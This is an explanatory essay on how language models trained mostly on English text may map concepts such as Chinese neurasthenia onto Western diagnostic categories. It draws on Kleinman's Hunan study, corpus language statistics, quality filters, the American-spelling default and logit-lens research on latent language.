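# Western academic categories in language models trained mostly on English, and how they distort concepts from other cultures

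## How a model can translate a word correctly and still misrepresent the concept

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers build one in two stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the larger, the program predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Whatever the model learns about "depression" or "democracy" at this stage comes from how those words are used in the corpus, since nobody supplies definitions. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers and comparisons in which people or other models pick the better answer. After that the internal numbers normally stay fixed, and users steer the model by *prompting*, which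 means writing a question, some instructions, or a request to answer as someone from Lagos would.

Most of the training text is in English, and the English share is even higher in the scholarly part. A model fluent in Hindi or Chinese may therefore still sort what people say in those languages into Western categories, meaning those of the English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The problem is easy to miss because the translation can be correct. The Chinese diagnosis *shenjing shuairuo* means "weakness of nerves", and its usual English equivalent is "neurasthenia". A model that gives both has translated the term correctly. But if it adds that the patient really has depression, it treats as settled a question that psychiatrists and anthropologists have disputed for more than forty years.

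### Neurasthenia in Hunan

In *Rethinking Psychiatry*, the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman describes interviewing Mrs. Lin, a 28-year-old schoolteacher, at Hunan Medical College in China in August 1980. She had suffered from headaches for six years, along with dizziness, fatigue and ringing in her ears. Her doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia and sent her to the psychiatric clinic over her objections. When Kleinman asked whether she felt depressed, she said she was unhappy, and wept. Her parents had died while Red Guards were abusing them during the Cultural Revolution, her husband beat her, and his family blamed her for a stillbirth. When Kleinman asked more questions, she reported poor sleep, guilt, hopelessness and passing thoughts of suicide.

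Mrs. Lin had major depressive disorder by American criteria. The Chinese psychiatrists in the room agreed that she was depressed, but they considered her depression a manifestation of neurasthenia. Mrs. Lin saw it the same way, and thought she could cope with her family if someone cured her headaches and exhaustion.

Her case fitted a pattern. In Kleinman's field study, *Neurasthenia and Depression* (1982), 87 of 100 neurasthenia patients met the criteria for major depressive disorder in DSM-III, the American Psychiatric Association's 1980 manual. Yet Ryder, Yang and Heine report in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress* that only 9 percent of patients had depressed mood as a chief complaint, while 90 percent had headache, 78 percent insomnia, 73 percent dizziness and about half various pains.

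The 87 is the number of patients who fit the DSM-III checklist, which doesn't establish that the checklist is valid in Hunan. Many Chinese psychiatrists nevertheless read it as a count of misdiagnoses, according to the medical anthropologist Hsuan-Ying Huang in *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*. Kleinman (1977), in *Depression, Somatization and the "New Cross-Cultural Psychiatry"*, had already used the term *category fallacy* for the mistake of applying a category developed in one culture to people in another without showing that it is valid there.

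Kleinman explains the gap with an imaginary case. Ten American psychiatrists, trained in the same method, interview ten recently widowed American Indians. Nine times out of ten, they agree that the same seven people hear the dead spouse calling from the afterworld. Their *reliability* is excellent because different observers report the same thing. But if they record this as a "hallucination", a sign of abnormality, their diagnosis is wrong and lacks *validity*, because in many American Indian tribes hearing the dead is an expected part of mourning. Physicians had asked Kleinman on four real occasions to certify such mourners as psychotic.

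Rediagnosis can also run the other way. China's own manual of 1995, as Ryder and colleagues set it out, required three of five groups of symptoms for neurasthenia:

- troubled vexation or being easily aroused
- unpleasant mental excitement, with thoughts that will not stop
- quick mental fatigue, with poor memory and concentration
- nervous pain, such as a tight or swollen feeling in the head
- disturbed sleep

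If clinicians applied that list to depressed Americans, many would presumably be diagnosed with neurasthenia. Nobody would conclude from this alone that American psychiatrists had been misdiagnosing them.

The response to treatment is better evidence for depression. Kleinman judged that 70 percent of the patients with major depression improved substantially on antidepressants and 87 percent improved at least somewhat. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the drugs were tricyclics, which doctors also prescribe for chronic pain, and 44 of the 100 patients had chronic pain. Fewer patients cut back on seeking help than improved in their symptoms, and far fewer felt less impaired in their social lives. For three-quarters of the patients, the social uses of the illness mainly concerned work. An anthropologist might say that Mrs. Lin was demoralized for obvious social reasons and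 that neither diagnosis identified the cause.

The fallacy is a missing step in the argument, and "depression" may still be the right category. *Neurasthenia and Depression* ends with a compromise, in which neurasthenia is a culturally patterned experience of illness that may be related to depression, to other diseases, or to accepted ways of expressing distress. Huang reports that Kleinman cautioned much later that missed depression might be the more pressing problem in China, since doctors can treat it.

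### Inside and outside descriptions

Anthropologists call a description *emic* if it uses a community's own categories and *etic* if it uses an outside observer's. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) trace the terms to 1950s linguistics in *Emic and Etic*, an entry in the Cambridge Encyclopedia of Anthropology. In anthropology, "etic" came to stand for the ambition of an objective science of culture, and "emic" for the attempt to understand the world from other people's points of view. Mrs. Lin's account of her neurasthenia is emic, while the label "major depressive disorder", applied to her in 1980, is etic.

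Any comparison of two societies needs some etic description, and using it is not in itself an error. Ryder and colleagues connect the etic approach with *universalists*, who hold that the same disorders underlie different outward forms. If universalists are right, it matters little that Americans wrote the criteria, because careful researchers anywhere would have written much the same ones. *Relativists* hold that culture shapes the disorder itself as well as its presentation. Ryder and colleagues class Kleinman's 1977 work as relativist.

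Treating an outside category as neutral can distort a concept. Jenkins, Kleinman and Good observe that American psychiatry defined depression as a disorder of mood with associated bodily symptoms, which presupposes a Western division between mind and body. Researchers use the word "somatization" for the presentation of distress through the body. The word relies on the same division, since it implies that the real illness is psychological and that a headache is only a symptom of it. One could equally start from the body and ask why Westerners "psychologize". *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirmayer, 2001) reports that somatization occurs everywhere, which makes it hard to treat as a peculiarity of non-Western patients.

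Psychology has a wider version of this problem. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) argued that psychologists had drawn conclusions about human beings in general from samples that were mostly *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). It found that people from such societies are unusual on many measures. Heine had argued earlier, with Ryder and Yang, that most psychology assumes a separate, self-contained self, which may be the exotic one by world standards. A model trained on this literature therefore learns findings about a narrow group of people that are often worded as findings about everyone.

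### Four failures that look alike

Complaints about the cultural skew of language models usually run several problems together. At least four are worth separating:

- *A missing fact.* Asked which utensils people in China usually use, a model answers "chopsticks" and leaves out the spoon.
- *A foreign value judgment.* A woman in Seoul asks whether to leave her ageing parents for a job abroad, and the model treats her career as the obvious priority.
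- *A foreign default example.* Asked to continue a story set in an Arab city, in Arabic, a model fills it with Western references.
- *A foreign category.* A model correctly translates the Hindi *man ka bhoj* as "burden on the mind", then records it as a symptom of a depressive disorder.

The chopsticks and Arabic story examples are based on results collected in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models Require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025). Those results come from tests of GPT-4 and other models that have since been replaced, and current models may well do better. The woman in Seoul is invented, but her example resembles a finding in the same survey, that models could recognise how values differ between countries and still fail to adjust their advice.

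The Hindi phrase comes from Kandala, Kandala and colleagues (2025), *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages*, which proposes linking everyday expressions of distress to diagnostic manuals. The paper doesn't test whether models make the mistake, and some of its examples are weak. It translates *mera mann chintit hai*, for instance, as "I am feeling anxious", and Western manuals already cover anxiety. *Ghabraahat* is a better example. Kandala and colleagues gloss it as a common word for passing stress or sadness, which may correspond to symptoms of anxiety if it persists but does not indicate a diagnosis by itself. A competent translator could render it as "anxiety", which a careless reader could mistake for the disorder.

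Distorted concepts result from foreign categories, which need separate treatment because the usual remedies do not fix them. A developer can correct a missing fact by supplying it, but a model could score full marks on a quiz about the symptoms, history and Chinese name of neurasthenia and still classify every patient with it as depressed. The four failures overlap in practice, since a foreign category can bring a foreign value judgment with it. For example, calling a widow's experience a hallucination already judges it abnormal.

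### The causal claim, link by link

Plum and colleagues call the uneven representation of cultures in training data a major reason for the narrow viewpoint of language models. They argue this in a position paper, using other people's experiments, and their claim is a chain of five claims, each of which could be false.

1. *The corpus is mostly English.* This is a matter of counting. But English is not the same thing as Western: a newspaper in Nairobi or a law review in Delhi adds English text too.

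2. *The scholarship in it carries Western categories.* *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a set of psychiatric test questions for language models, draws mostly on Western sources, American textbooks above all. Its developers warn that a high score therefore says little about readiness for clinics elsewhere. That is evidence about one test and the textbooks behind it, and only indirectly about a training corpus. English-language scholarship also includes Kleinman and the other critics of those textbooks.

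3. *The model learns the categories from that text.* They could also enter in post-training, through the people who write and rank the answers. Plum and colleagues cite a comparison of Chinese and American models in which each showed some of the values of its place of origin. Differences in the corpus would explain that result, and so would differences in post-training.

4. *The model applies them to people elsewhere.* A model can contain a category without using it in the wrong place, and it can go wrong in other ways. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), a study of depression symptoms, found that models' answers often departed from the patterns clinicians report across cultures. Its authors suspect that some of the answers given in English reflect how Western writers portray Eastern patients. That would be a stereotype, which is a different fault from a misplaced diagnosis.

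5. *The result misleads someone.* The Hunan study is awkward for anyone who takes this for granted, since patients whom Kleinman rediagnosed by a foreign manual mostly got better on the drugs that went with the new diagnosis. Harm needs its own evidence, such as worse advice, a wrong referral, or a reader who comes away with a false idea of what people in another place believe.

If models misapply categories in ways that harm people, but these errors come from post-training rather than from the mostly English pretraining data, adding Hindi or Chinese text to that data may do little to fix them.

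### Whose categories are Western?

The word "Western" can wrongly suggest a single body of doctrine. Neurasthenia, supposedly a Chinese category, began as an American one. Huang recounts how the physician George Beard coined the term in 1869 for a disease of modern urban life. American psychiatry dropped it from its manual in 1980. The case against exporting American diagnoses also came largely from American academics. A model that reproduced Western scholarship faithfully would include this long disagreement, so when a model's output confidently equates neurasthenia with depression, it reflects only one side.

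Scholars outside the West adopt, rework and reject Western categories themselves, and the other mistake is to treat them as passive recipients. Neurasthenia reached China in the early twentieth century, probably through Japan, and caught on perhaps because it resembled *xu*, or deficiency, a core idea of traditional Chinese medicine. *Commercialising Everyday Distress* (2024) recounts how psychiatrists in Hong Kong discarded the label in the 1950s and practitioners of Chinese medicine took it over. *Managing Chineseness* (Wang 2022) examines how Taiwanese psychiatrists helped turn neurasthenia into a culture-specific disease. On the mainland, leading psychiatrists chose to switch to "depression" because they were anxious not to fall behind again after decades of isolation. Two of Kleinman's Hunan collaborators, Derson Young and Shuiyuan Xiao, attacked the study in print in 1993 as unscientific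 and defended psychiatry as a science of individuals. Since 2019, Chinese internet users have spoken of "political depression", which gives the imported diagnosis a political cause.

Patients also change, or perhaps they never quite matched the textbook account. *Beyond "Somatization" and "Psychologization"* (Dere, Sun and colleagues, 2013) compared 175 Chinese psychiatric outpatients with 107 Canadians of European descent. The Chinese patients mentioned depressed mood unprompted about as often as the Canadians did. A model that told a doctor today that Chinese patients express sadness through the body would be repeating a generalization from the 1970s and 1980s, and its answer might seem culturally sensitive. Anyone checking a model's answers needs to know how people in a particular place use a concept now, rather than how patients at a clinic in Changsha used it in 1980.

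## Checking how much of the training text is English and academic

The first claim in the argument, that the corpus is mostly English, is the easiest to check if the developer has published the counts. OpenAI published them for GPT-3 in 2020. English made up 92.65 percent of the words, and French came second with 1.8 percent. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) put English at 89.70 percent. Another 8.38 percent was classed as "unknown", which Meta attributed partly to computer code. All other languages made up the remaining 1.92 percent. German had the largest share of these, at 0.17 percent, and Swedish, with about ten million speakers, came slightly ahead of Chinese. Arabic and Hindi were too rare to appear in Meta's table.

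*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's full report, classes 8 percent of Llama 3's training *tokens* (the words and fragments of words that a model processes) as "multilingual". Writers often describe the model as "5 percent non-English", but Meta's announcement in April 2024 said "over 5 percent". The other 92 percent of the tokens in the full report included code and mathematics as well as English prose: 50 percent were general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, and 17 percent code. If all the general and reasoning text was English, Llama 3 had about nine English tokens for every token in another human language. For Llama 2 the ratio was about 47.

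These models are now outdated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish a breakdown of the training data by language for their leading models, so an auditor has to infer it from public sources that developers probably share and from what open developers disclose.

Open developers differ widely in how much non-English text they include. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists two large openly licensed collections, KL3M and Common Pile, that are English only. The dataset it introduces, also called Common Corpus, holds about two trillion tokens, with at least ten billion in each of nine languages. The maintainers of TxT360, another open dataset, told a user who asked for language statistics (Leon-Leee, in *about language distribution*) that they had discarded every non-English document from its web portion. By contrast, about 40 percent of the pretraining data for Apertus,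 a model Swiss universities released in 2025, was not English.

### English on the web and English in the corpus

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes the results. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the languages of its pages in August 2026, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Of these, 35.9 percent were in English only, 25.0 percent combined English with at least one other language, 37.3 percent contained no English, and 1.7 percent had no recorded language. The mix has changed slowly since January 2019, when the English-only share was 39.0 percent.

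*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives a single figure of 42.1 percent English. This is probably compatible with the count by Visokay and colleagues. Common Crawl's detector can find up to three languages on a page, but its public tables list only the main one (Common Crawl, 2024). A mostly English page with some Spanish therefore counts as English in those tables but as mixed in their count.

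In the same comparison by Wilson and colleagues, English has 18.5 percent of the world's speakers, so it is over-represented by a little more than a factor of two. German is also over-represented, with 5.7 percent of pages and 1.6 percent of speakers. Chinese is under-represented, with 5.6 percent of pages and 14.3 percent of speakers, and so is Arabic, with 0.7 percent of pages and 4.1 percent of speakers.

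None of these shares is exact. Common Crawl reports that the best of eight language detectors scored only 60 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false identifications, when tested on a new set of real web text. Errors of that size matter most for small languages, since detectors rarely mistake English for something else. Common Crawl (2024) also acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to contribute website addresses. A rival estimate from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity, puts English at about 20 percent of all web pages and Chinese at 19 percent (*www state of multilingualism*).

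Llama 2 allows a rough estimate of how much of the English in a model's corpus comes from the web itself and how much from the developer's selection. English makes up 89.70 percent of its corpus and the unknown category 8.38 percent, which leaves 1.92 percent for all other identified languages. The ratio of English to those languages is therefore about 47 to 1. The same ratio for the crawl depends on how mixed pages are counted.

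| Text | English (%) | Other languages (%) | English per unit of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl, August 2026, mixed pages counted as English | 60.9 | 37.3 | 1.6 |
| Crawl, August 2026, mixed pages left out | 35.9 | 37.3 | 0.96 |
| Crawl, August 2026, mixed pages counted as other | 35.9 | 62.3 | 0.58 |
| Crawl, main language of each page | 42.1 | 57.9 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2, unknown share left out | 89.70 | 1.92 | 47 |
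| Llama 2, whole unknown share counted as other | 89.70 | 10.30 | 8.7 |

By the count most favorable to English, the crawl has 1.6 English pages for each page without English. The ratio for Llama 2 is nearly 29 times as high. It would still be more than five times as high if all of the unknown share were text in other human languages, which is very unlikely because that share includes code. Most of the imbalance in Llama 2 therefore appears to come from choices about which text to collect and keep.

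The comparison is weakened because the crawl figures count pages, while developers normally measure training data in tokens. A few very long documents can greatly raise a language's token count. They are the main reason Latin ranks third by tokens, after German and English, in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus from German academic websites. English pages may well be longer than average, but to explain the whole gap they would have to be nearly 29 times as long as pages in other languages, which is hard to believe. Token counts also overstate the amount of content in Hindi or Arabic relative to English, because the software that splits text into tokens usually cuts those languages into more pieces.

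The dates and sources don't match either, because Meta collected its text years before August 2026 and not only from Common Crawl. The difference in dates should matter little, since the language mix has changed slowly. The other sources matter more, but choosing them was also part of the selection. We can therefore be much more confident in the direction of the difference than in the exact figure of 29, which is best read as "a lot".

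Publicly shared datasets show a milder version of the same pattern. Wilson and colleagues examined Hugging Face, the main public site for AI datasets. Among text datasets with a language label, English-only datasets made up 57.4 percent of the volume and 79.4 percent of the downloads. Only about a tenth of all datasets on the site had a language label.

AI now writes some of the English on the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, compared with 17.0 percent of pages without English. The estimate for other languages is less certain because one of the two detectors caught too little AI text in them to be useful, so the researchers ran it only on English. Some developers also generate training text deliberately. According to Wilson and colleagues, about 40 percent of the roughly ten trillion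 tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic. If earlier models did sort foreign concepts into Western categories, a new corpus will contain some of their output, and a count by language will record it only as English.

### The scholarly layer

The share of academic text varies even more across documented corpora than the share of English. The Pile, an open collection from 2020, drew 14.4 percent of its text from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Another 3.1 percent came from biomedical abstracts and 9.0 percent from arXiv, which holds mostly physics, mathematics and computer science papers. Philosophy papers made up 0.4 percent, and anthropology had no component of its own. Only 2.5 percent of the training text for Meta's first Llama model (2023) came from arXiv, and the corpus had no separate medical component. The academic share of a current commercial model's training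 text could be within this range or outside it.

The kind of academic text matters as much as the amount. Training on The Pile would have exposed a model to the vocabulary of clinical research far more often than to arguments about whether a clinical category applies across cultures. General web crawls add to the imbalance because, as Langlais and colleagues point out, they mostly collect web pages, such as the abstracts of papers, and miss the full PDFs. An abstract usually states how many patients met the criteria for depression, while any discussion of whether those criteria were valid in that population tends to come much later in the paper.

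Nearly all of this scholarly text was English by design. Langlais and colleagues describe the arXiv and PubMed Central parts of The Pile as exclusively English. The Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a standard source of academic text, had 81.1 million articles in English when it appeared in 2020. It may since have broadened. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) filtered a March 2026 snapshot to keep only English, which suggests that the corpus also contained other languages. Their models are small ones for comparing papers and patents, not chat assistants, but the filtering step is typical.

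*SciLaD* (Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a step removes. The team downloaded 31.6 million open-access PDFs, of which 77.1 percent were in English. More than seven million were in other languages, most commonly Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. For the training set, the team kept only the English papers, then removed poor text and duplicates, which left about 11 million. The papers in other languages are available in a separate, unfiltered release, so a developer who chooses the training set for its clean text gets only English papers.

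Developers choose which languages to include in academic training text, as they do with web text. *RefinedGAW* labels the language of each document and keeps them all, and German and English together make up 76 percent of the result. The training data for BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, included HAL, the French national archive of research papers.

Whether scholarship is as English as these corpora suggest depends on the discipline and on where one looks. In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano and colleagues (2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014. Of the 75,513 they found, 35.6 percent were not in English, even though one might expect English to dominate in a natural science. An English-only search would have missed those documents, and a database that mostly indexes English journals would be similarly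 misleading.

In the social sciences and humanities, which matter most for concepts of politics and knowledge, researchers routinely publish in local languages. *Multilingual Publishing in the Social Sciences and Humanities* (Kulczycki et al., 2020) covers 164,218 journal articles from seven European countries. Among researchers with at least three articles between 2013 and 2015, more than a third had published in two or more languages. The study is limited to Europe, so it gives no share for India or Brazil. It suggests that an English filter removes more from these fields than from physics, and that it removes part of the work of individual researchers. For example, a Polish sociologist might write up the theory in English for an international journal and the account of a particular town in Polish, and the filter would keep only the theory.

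### Filters for quality

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect, since much of it is advertising, menus and gibberish. Many do this with a classifier, a small program that learns to tell two sets of text apart by their words. One set contains texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books, or pages that Reddit users have linked to, and the other contains ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good set, and developers discard most pages with low scores. They don't have to define "quality" explicitly, because their choice of examples determines which pages score well.

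Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools scored higher, as did those from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, which weakens the defense that students at these schools simply wrote better. Reliable news sources did not consistently outscore unreliable ones, and winning a literary prize did not predict a high score.

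All the writers were American students, so the experiment concerns class and place within one country. It does not show that such a filter would reject a Kenyan newspaper or an ethnography of mourning, but it does show how that could happen without anybody intending it. If the filter's examples of good text include few texts of a certain kind, it can give a well-written text of that kind a low score.

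Later filters work on the same principle with different examples. For FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, developers at Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model rate a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings, including any skew in them. A page that reads like a school textbook will score well. Textbooks usually present the categories of a field as settled, so one might guess that this filter favors "neurasthenia is an outdated term for depression" over a long account of why people disagree, but this needs testing.

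It would be wrong to assume that every quality filter favors English. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compares the scores that several classifiers give to English and non-English websites. The median score from the classifier for DCLM, a large open corpus, was 0.001 for English sites and 0.289 for non-English ones. For Nemotron Quality, another classifier, it was 0.487 for English and 0.369 for the rest, and for FineWeb-Edu the two medians were almost equal. (The scales differ, so one can compare languages within a classifier but not scores between classifiers.)

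The DCLM result probably shows that the score means little outside English, not that the classifier is biased toward other languages. The study itself treats the result as score inflation, and a classifier has no sound basis for rating text unlike its training examples. Even a high score may never help a page in Hindi, because some developers, including TxT360's, remove other languages before applying any quality filter.

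An auditor with access to the filter can test it directly rather than argue from its design. The auditor would collect pairs of texts on the same subject and of similar length, such as a clinical summary of grief in a particular community and an account of it by someone from that community, and compare how many of each kind pass. Both should be in English at first, because otherwise a low pass rate for the community members' accounts could just mean that the classifier handles a language such as Yoruba badly.

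### Language is not framework

Suppose an audit finds that a corpus is 90 percent English and that its academic part is entirely English. The main objection to using this as evidence is that it describes the language of the text, while the claim is about the concepts in it.

Some of the English text comes from outside the West, since universities in India, Nigeria and Singapore publish much of their research in English. The English part of a corpus leans toward American usage, but it also contains much of the world's anthropology, including journals such as *Transcultural Psychiatry* that mainly examine how far psychiatric categories apply across cultures. Removing English text at random would lose some of the best material on concepts from other cultures.

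Text in other languages is also full of Western categories. The World Health Organization publishes its classification of diseases in Chinese and Arabic as well as English, and medical students learn from it. Because mainland Chinese psychiatrists adopted the category "depression", a recent Chinese textbook may give less support to the diagnosis of neurasthenia than an American anthropologist's work does. Much Arabic web text deals with Western subjects. Corpora described as multilingual are also often mostly European. The cultural heritage part of Common Corpus covers 13 main languages, from French to Greek, all of them European, with small amounts of Arabic, Bengali, Persian, Sanskrit and Urdu. A developer could halve the English share of a corpus by adding such material without making the corpus any less Western.

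Language counts are still useful, despite the strong objection to treating them as a measure of cultural skew. Some descriptions of distress or authority exist mainly in the language of the people concerned, in novels, advice columns, court records and sermons, and a corpus that is 0.13 percent Chinese can contain very few of the Chinese ones. A language's share of the corpus therefore limits how much of this material a model can have been trained on, though it doesn't show which categories dominate the rest of the text.

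Separating language from framework requires counting frameworks directly. For neurasthenia, an auditor could draw several hundred passages that mention it from the English part of an open corpus, and several hundred that mention *shenjing shuairuo* from the Chinese part. Readers who know both literatures would then sort each passage by how it treats the condition: as an illness in its own right, as depression under another name, as a response to social trouble, or as a historical curiosity. They would work independently so that the auditor could check how often they agree. If most of the Chinese passages also treat it as depression, adding more Chinese text of the same kind would probably do little. If the Chinese passages treat it as a separate illness and the English ones rarely do, the language share is a reasonable stand-in for the framework.

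Such a count would still describe only the corpus. To find out whether the language or the academic framework affects a model, researchers would need to train several small models that are identical except for the added text. One would get clinical textbooks in English and another the same textbooks in Chinese. Two more would get accounts that use the local category, one in each language. If only the two textbook models turn neurasthenia into depression, the framework is responsible. If only the two models given English text do so, the cause is something about the language itself, perhaps the associations that the English word "neurasthenia" already has in the rest of the corpus.

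Translation would be the hard part of this experiment. If a translator rendered *shenjing shuairuo* as "depression" even occasionally, the text would contain the Western category it was supposed to lack, so bilingual specialists would have to check the key terms by hand.

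## Finding the stage of training at which the skew appears

A skew in the corpus may never reach a model's answers, and post-training can introduce one that the corpus did not have. To locate the source, an auditor has to measure the same thing in the training data, in the model's internal numbers and in the text it produces. This is hard for a concept like neurasthenia and much easier for spelling, because a text search can count spellings but not ideas.

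### American English as a worked example

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. In 1,538 pairs only the spelling differs, as in "color" and "colour". The other 275 are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair they counted both forms in a body of text and calculated the American share:

$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{American}} + f_{\text{British}}}$$

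Here *f* is how often a form occurs. If a corpus contains "color" 7,500 times and "colour" 2,500 times, the American share for that pair is 7,500 / 10,000, or 0.75. A share of 0.5 means no preference.

American forms were the majority in all six pretraining corpora. For spelling, their share ranged from 72.9 percent in Wikipedia to 86.8 percent in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61.4 to 75.0 percent. Nayeem and Rafiei then examined 21 public post-training datasets, which contained 28.9 million occurrences of the listed forms. American forms made up 76.17 percent of these occurrences overall, and between 65.3 and 89.7 percent in each dataset.

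These counts are rough because they mostly ignore context. "Lift" normally counts as British even in "lift the lid", and "organize" counts as American although Oxford University Press also prefers it. These two errors bias the counts in opposite directions, and neither seems large enough to reverse the result.

The next stage to check is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Most of the nine tokenizers in the study split British forms into more tokens than American ones. GPT-4's averaged 2.27 tokens for the American vocabulary words and 2.64 for the British ones. StableLM 2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer reuses an American component, so it splits every form on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

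Nayeem and Rafiei also measured *prediction cost*, which is how improbable a model finds a text. For a sentence of *T* tokens it is

$$\text{cost} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

One study compared sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", keeping only pairs with the same number of tokens. It tested a *base model* (the model after pretraining only) and a post-trained version from each of five model families. All ten models gave the British sentence a lower probability, and in every family the gap was wider after post-training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in natural log probability grew from 0.189 to 0.264 per token. For a six-token sentence, that would make the American version about three times as probable as the British one before post-training and about five times as probable after it.

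The final test measured the models' own writing. Ten models answered 300 search questions and 300 Reddit questions, and a program that was 93 percent accurate on news articles classified the answers. When the instructions asked only for "English", 66 to 79 percent of each model's answers leaned American. Asking for British English reduced GPT-4o's figure on the search questions from 79.0 to 45.3 percent, but StableLM 2's only from 74.0 to 69.7.

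The preference for American English therefore appears in the pretraining data and in base models, and is stronger in post-trained models. Nayeem and Rafiei say that this traces a pattern but does not prove its cause. Doing so would require retraining a model on rebalanced data, replacing its tokenizer, or changing only the post-training.

For concepts, the dialect result is only an analogy. "Color" and "colour" mean the same thing, so a preference between them concerns form alone. Psychiatrists dispute whether "neurasthenia" and "depression" name the same illness, so nobody can draw up a neutral list of matched pairs. An auditor could still compare the log-probabilities a model assigns to "neurasthenia is a form of depression" and "neurasthenia is distinct from depression". The difference within a single model would mean little, since the sentences differ in wording as well as in meaning.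 A change in that difference between the base model and the post-trained one would be more informative, because the wording stays the same.

### Reading the layers in between

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each of the model's layers adds an adjustment to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *U* to give every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities.

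Because the vector has the same length at every layer, researchers can apply this last step early. Applying it after layer 40 of 80, for example, shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Researchers call this technique the *logit lens* and use it to estimate a model's *latent language*, the language its internal states are closest to while it processes a prompt.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. The experiment went as follows:

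1. They selected 139 Chinese words that Llama 2 stores as single tokens and that have single-token English translations.
2. They showed the model four words in another language, such as French, with their Chinese translations, and then a fifth word without one, such as *fleur*.
3. At each layer, they read off the probability of the correct Chinese character, 花, and of the English word "flower".

The task contains no English. Yet in the largest model, which has 80 layers, English answers such as "flower" were more probable than the Chinese ones from about layer 41 to layer 70. Neither language stood out in the earlier layers, and the Chinese answers became more probable only in the last ten.

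Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. They considered it too simple to say that the model translates the French into English, works on it in English and translates the result into Chinese. Most of the content of the middle-layer vectors had no bearing on the choice of the next token, so the logit lens could not detect it.

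In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences rather than single words, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The model represented the words that carried most of the meaning in a form close to English before producing them in the target language. They also altered the model's internal states directly, a technique called steering, and this worked better when they derived the alteration from English text. The steering results are stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because they show that the English-like directions affect what the model does.

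Work from 2026 is divided. *LinguaMap* (2026) treats these results, along with others, as evidence of "English-thinking". *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in R1-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, internal states were more similar to the English ones for widely used languages than for rarer languages. But this similarity doesn't show that the other languages converge on English, because the same result would appear if all the well-represented languages converged on a shared space that belonged to none of them. The paper cites other research that found such a space.

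The most direct challenge comes from Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, who applied three methods to the same internal states:

- the ordinary logit lens
- a *tuned lens*, which first learns to convert middle-layer vectors into the form that the last layer expects
- a statistical comparison of each vector with those typical of each language

On exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary logit lens showed much more English than the other two methods, which mostly favored the language of the question.

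Nobody can check which method is right, since there is no independent record of a model's latent language. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, which is not in English, so it may hide an English stage that was there. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

When Bayazit and colleagues gave models translation tasks that didn't involve English, English words competed strongly in Llama 2, less in the multilingual model Aya 23, and least in Apertus, a Swiss model pretrained on far more non-English data than Llama 2. This is consistent with the pretraining mix shaping the latent language, although the three models also differ in other ways. Post-training made little difference. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the largest current models may behave differently.

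"Models think in English" is therefore a fair description of Llama 2 when examined with the ordinary logit lens, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a claim about language models in general.

### English words and Western concepts

A model could think in English without thinking in Western categories. "Flower" is a good equivalent of 花, and a model that passes through "neurasthenia" while writing about *shenjing shuairuo* has used the standard translation. Passing through "depression" would be better evidence of a Western category, though it might only reflect that the two words often appear together. A model could also process the whole question in Chinese and still reduce neurasthenia to depression, if it had learned to do so from Chinese psychiatrists.

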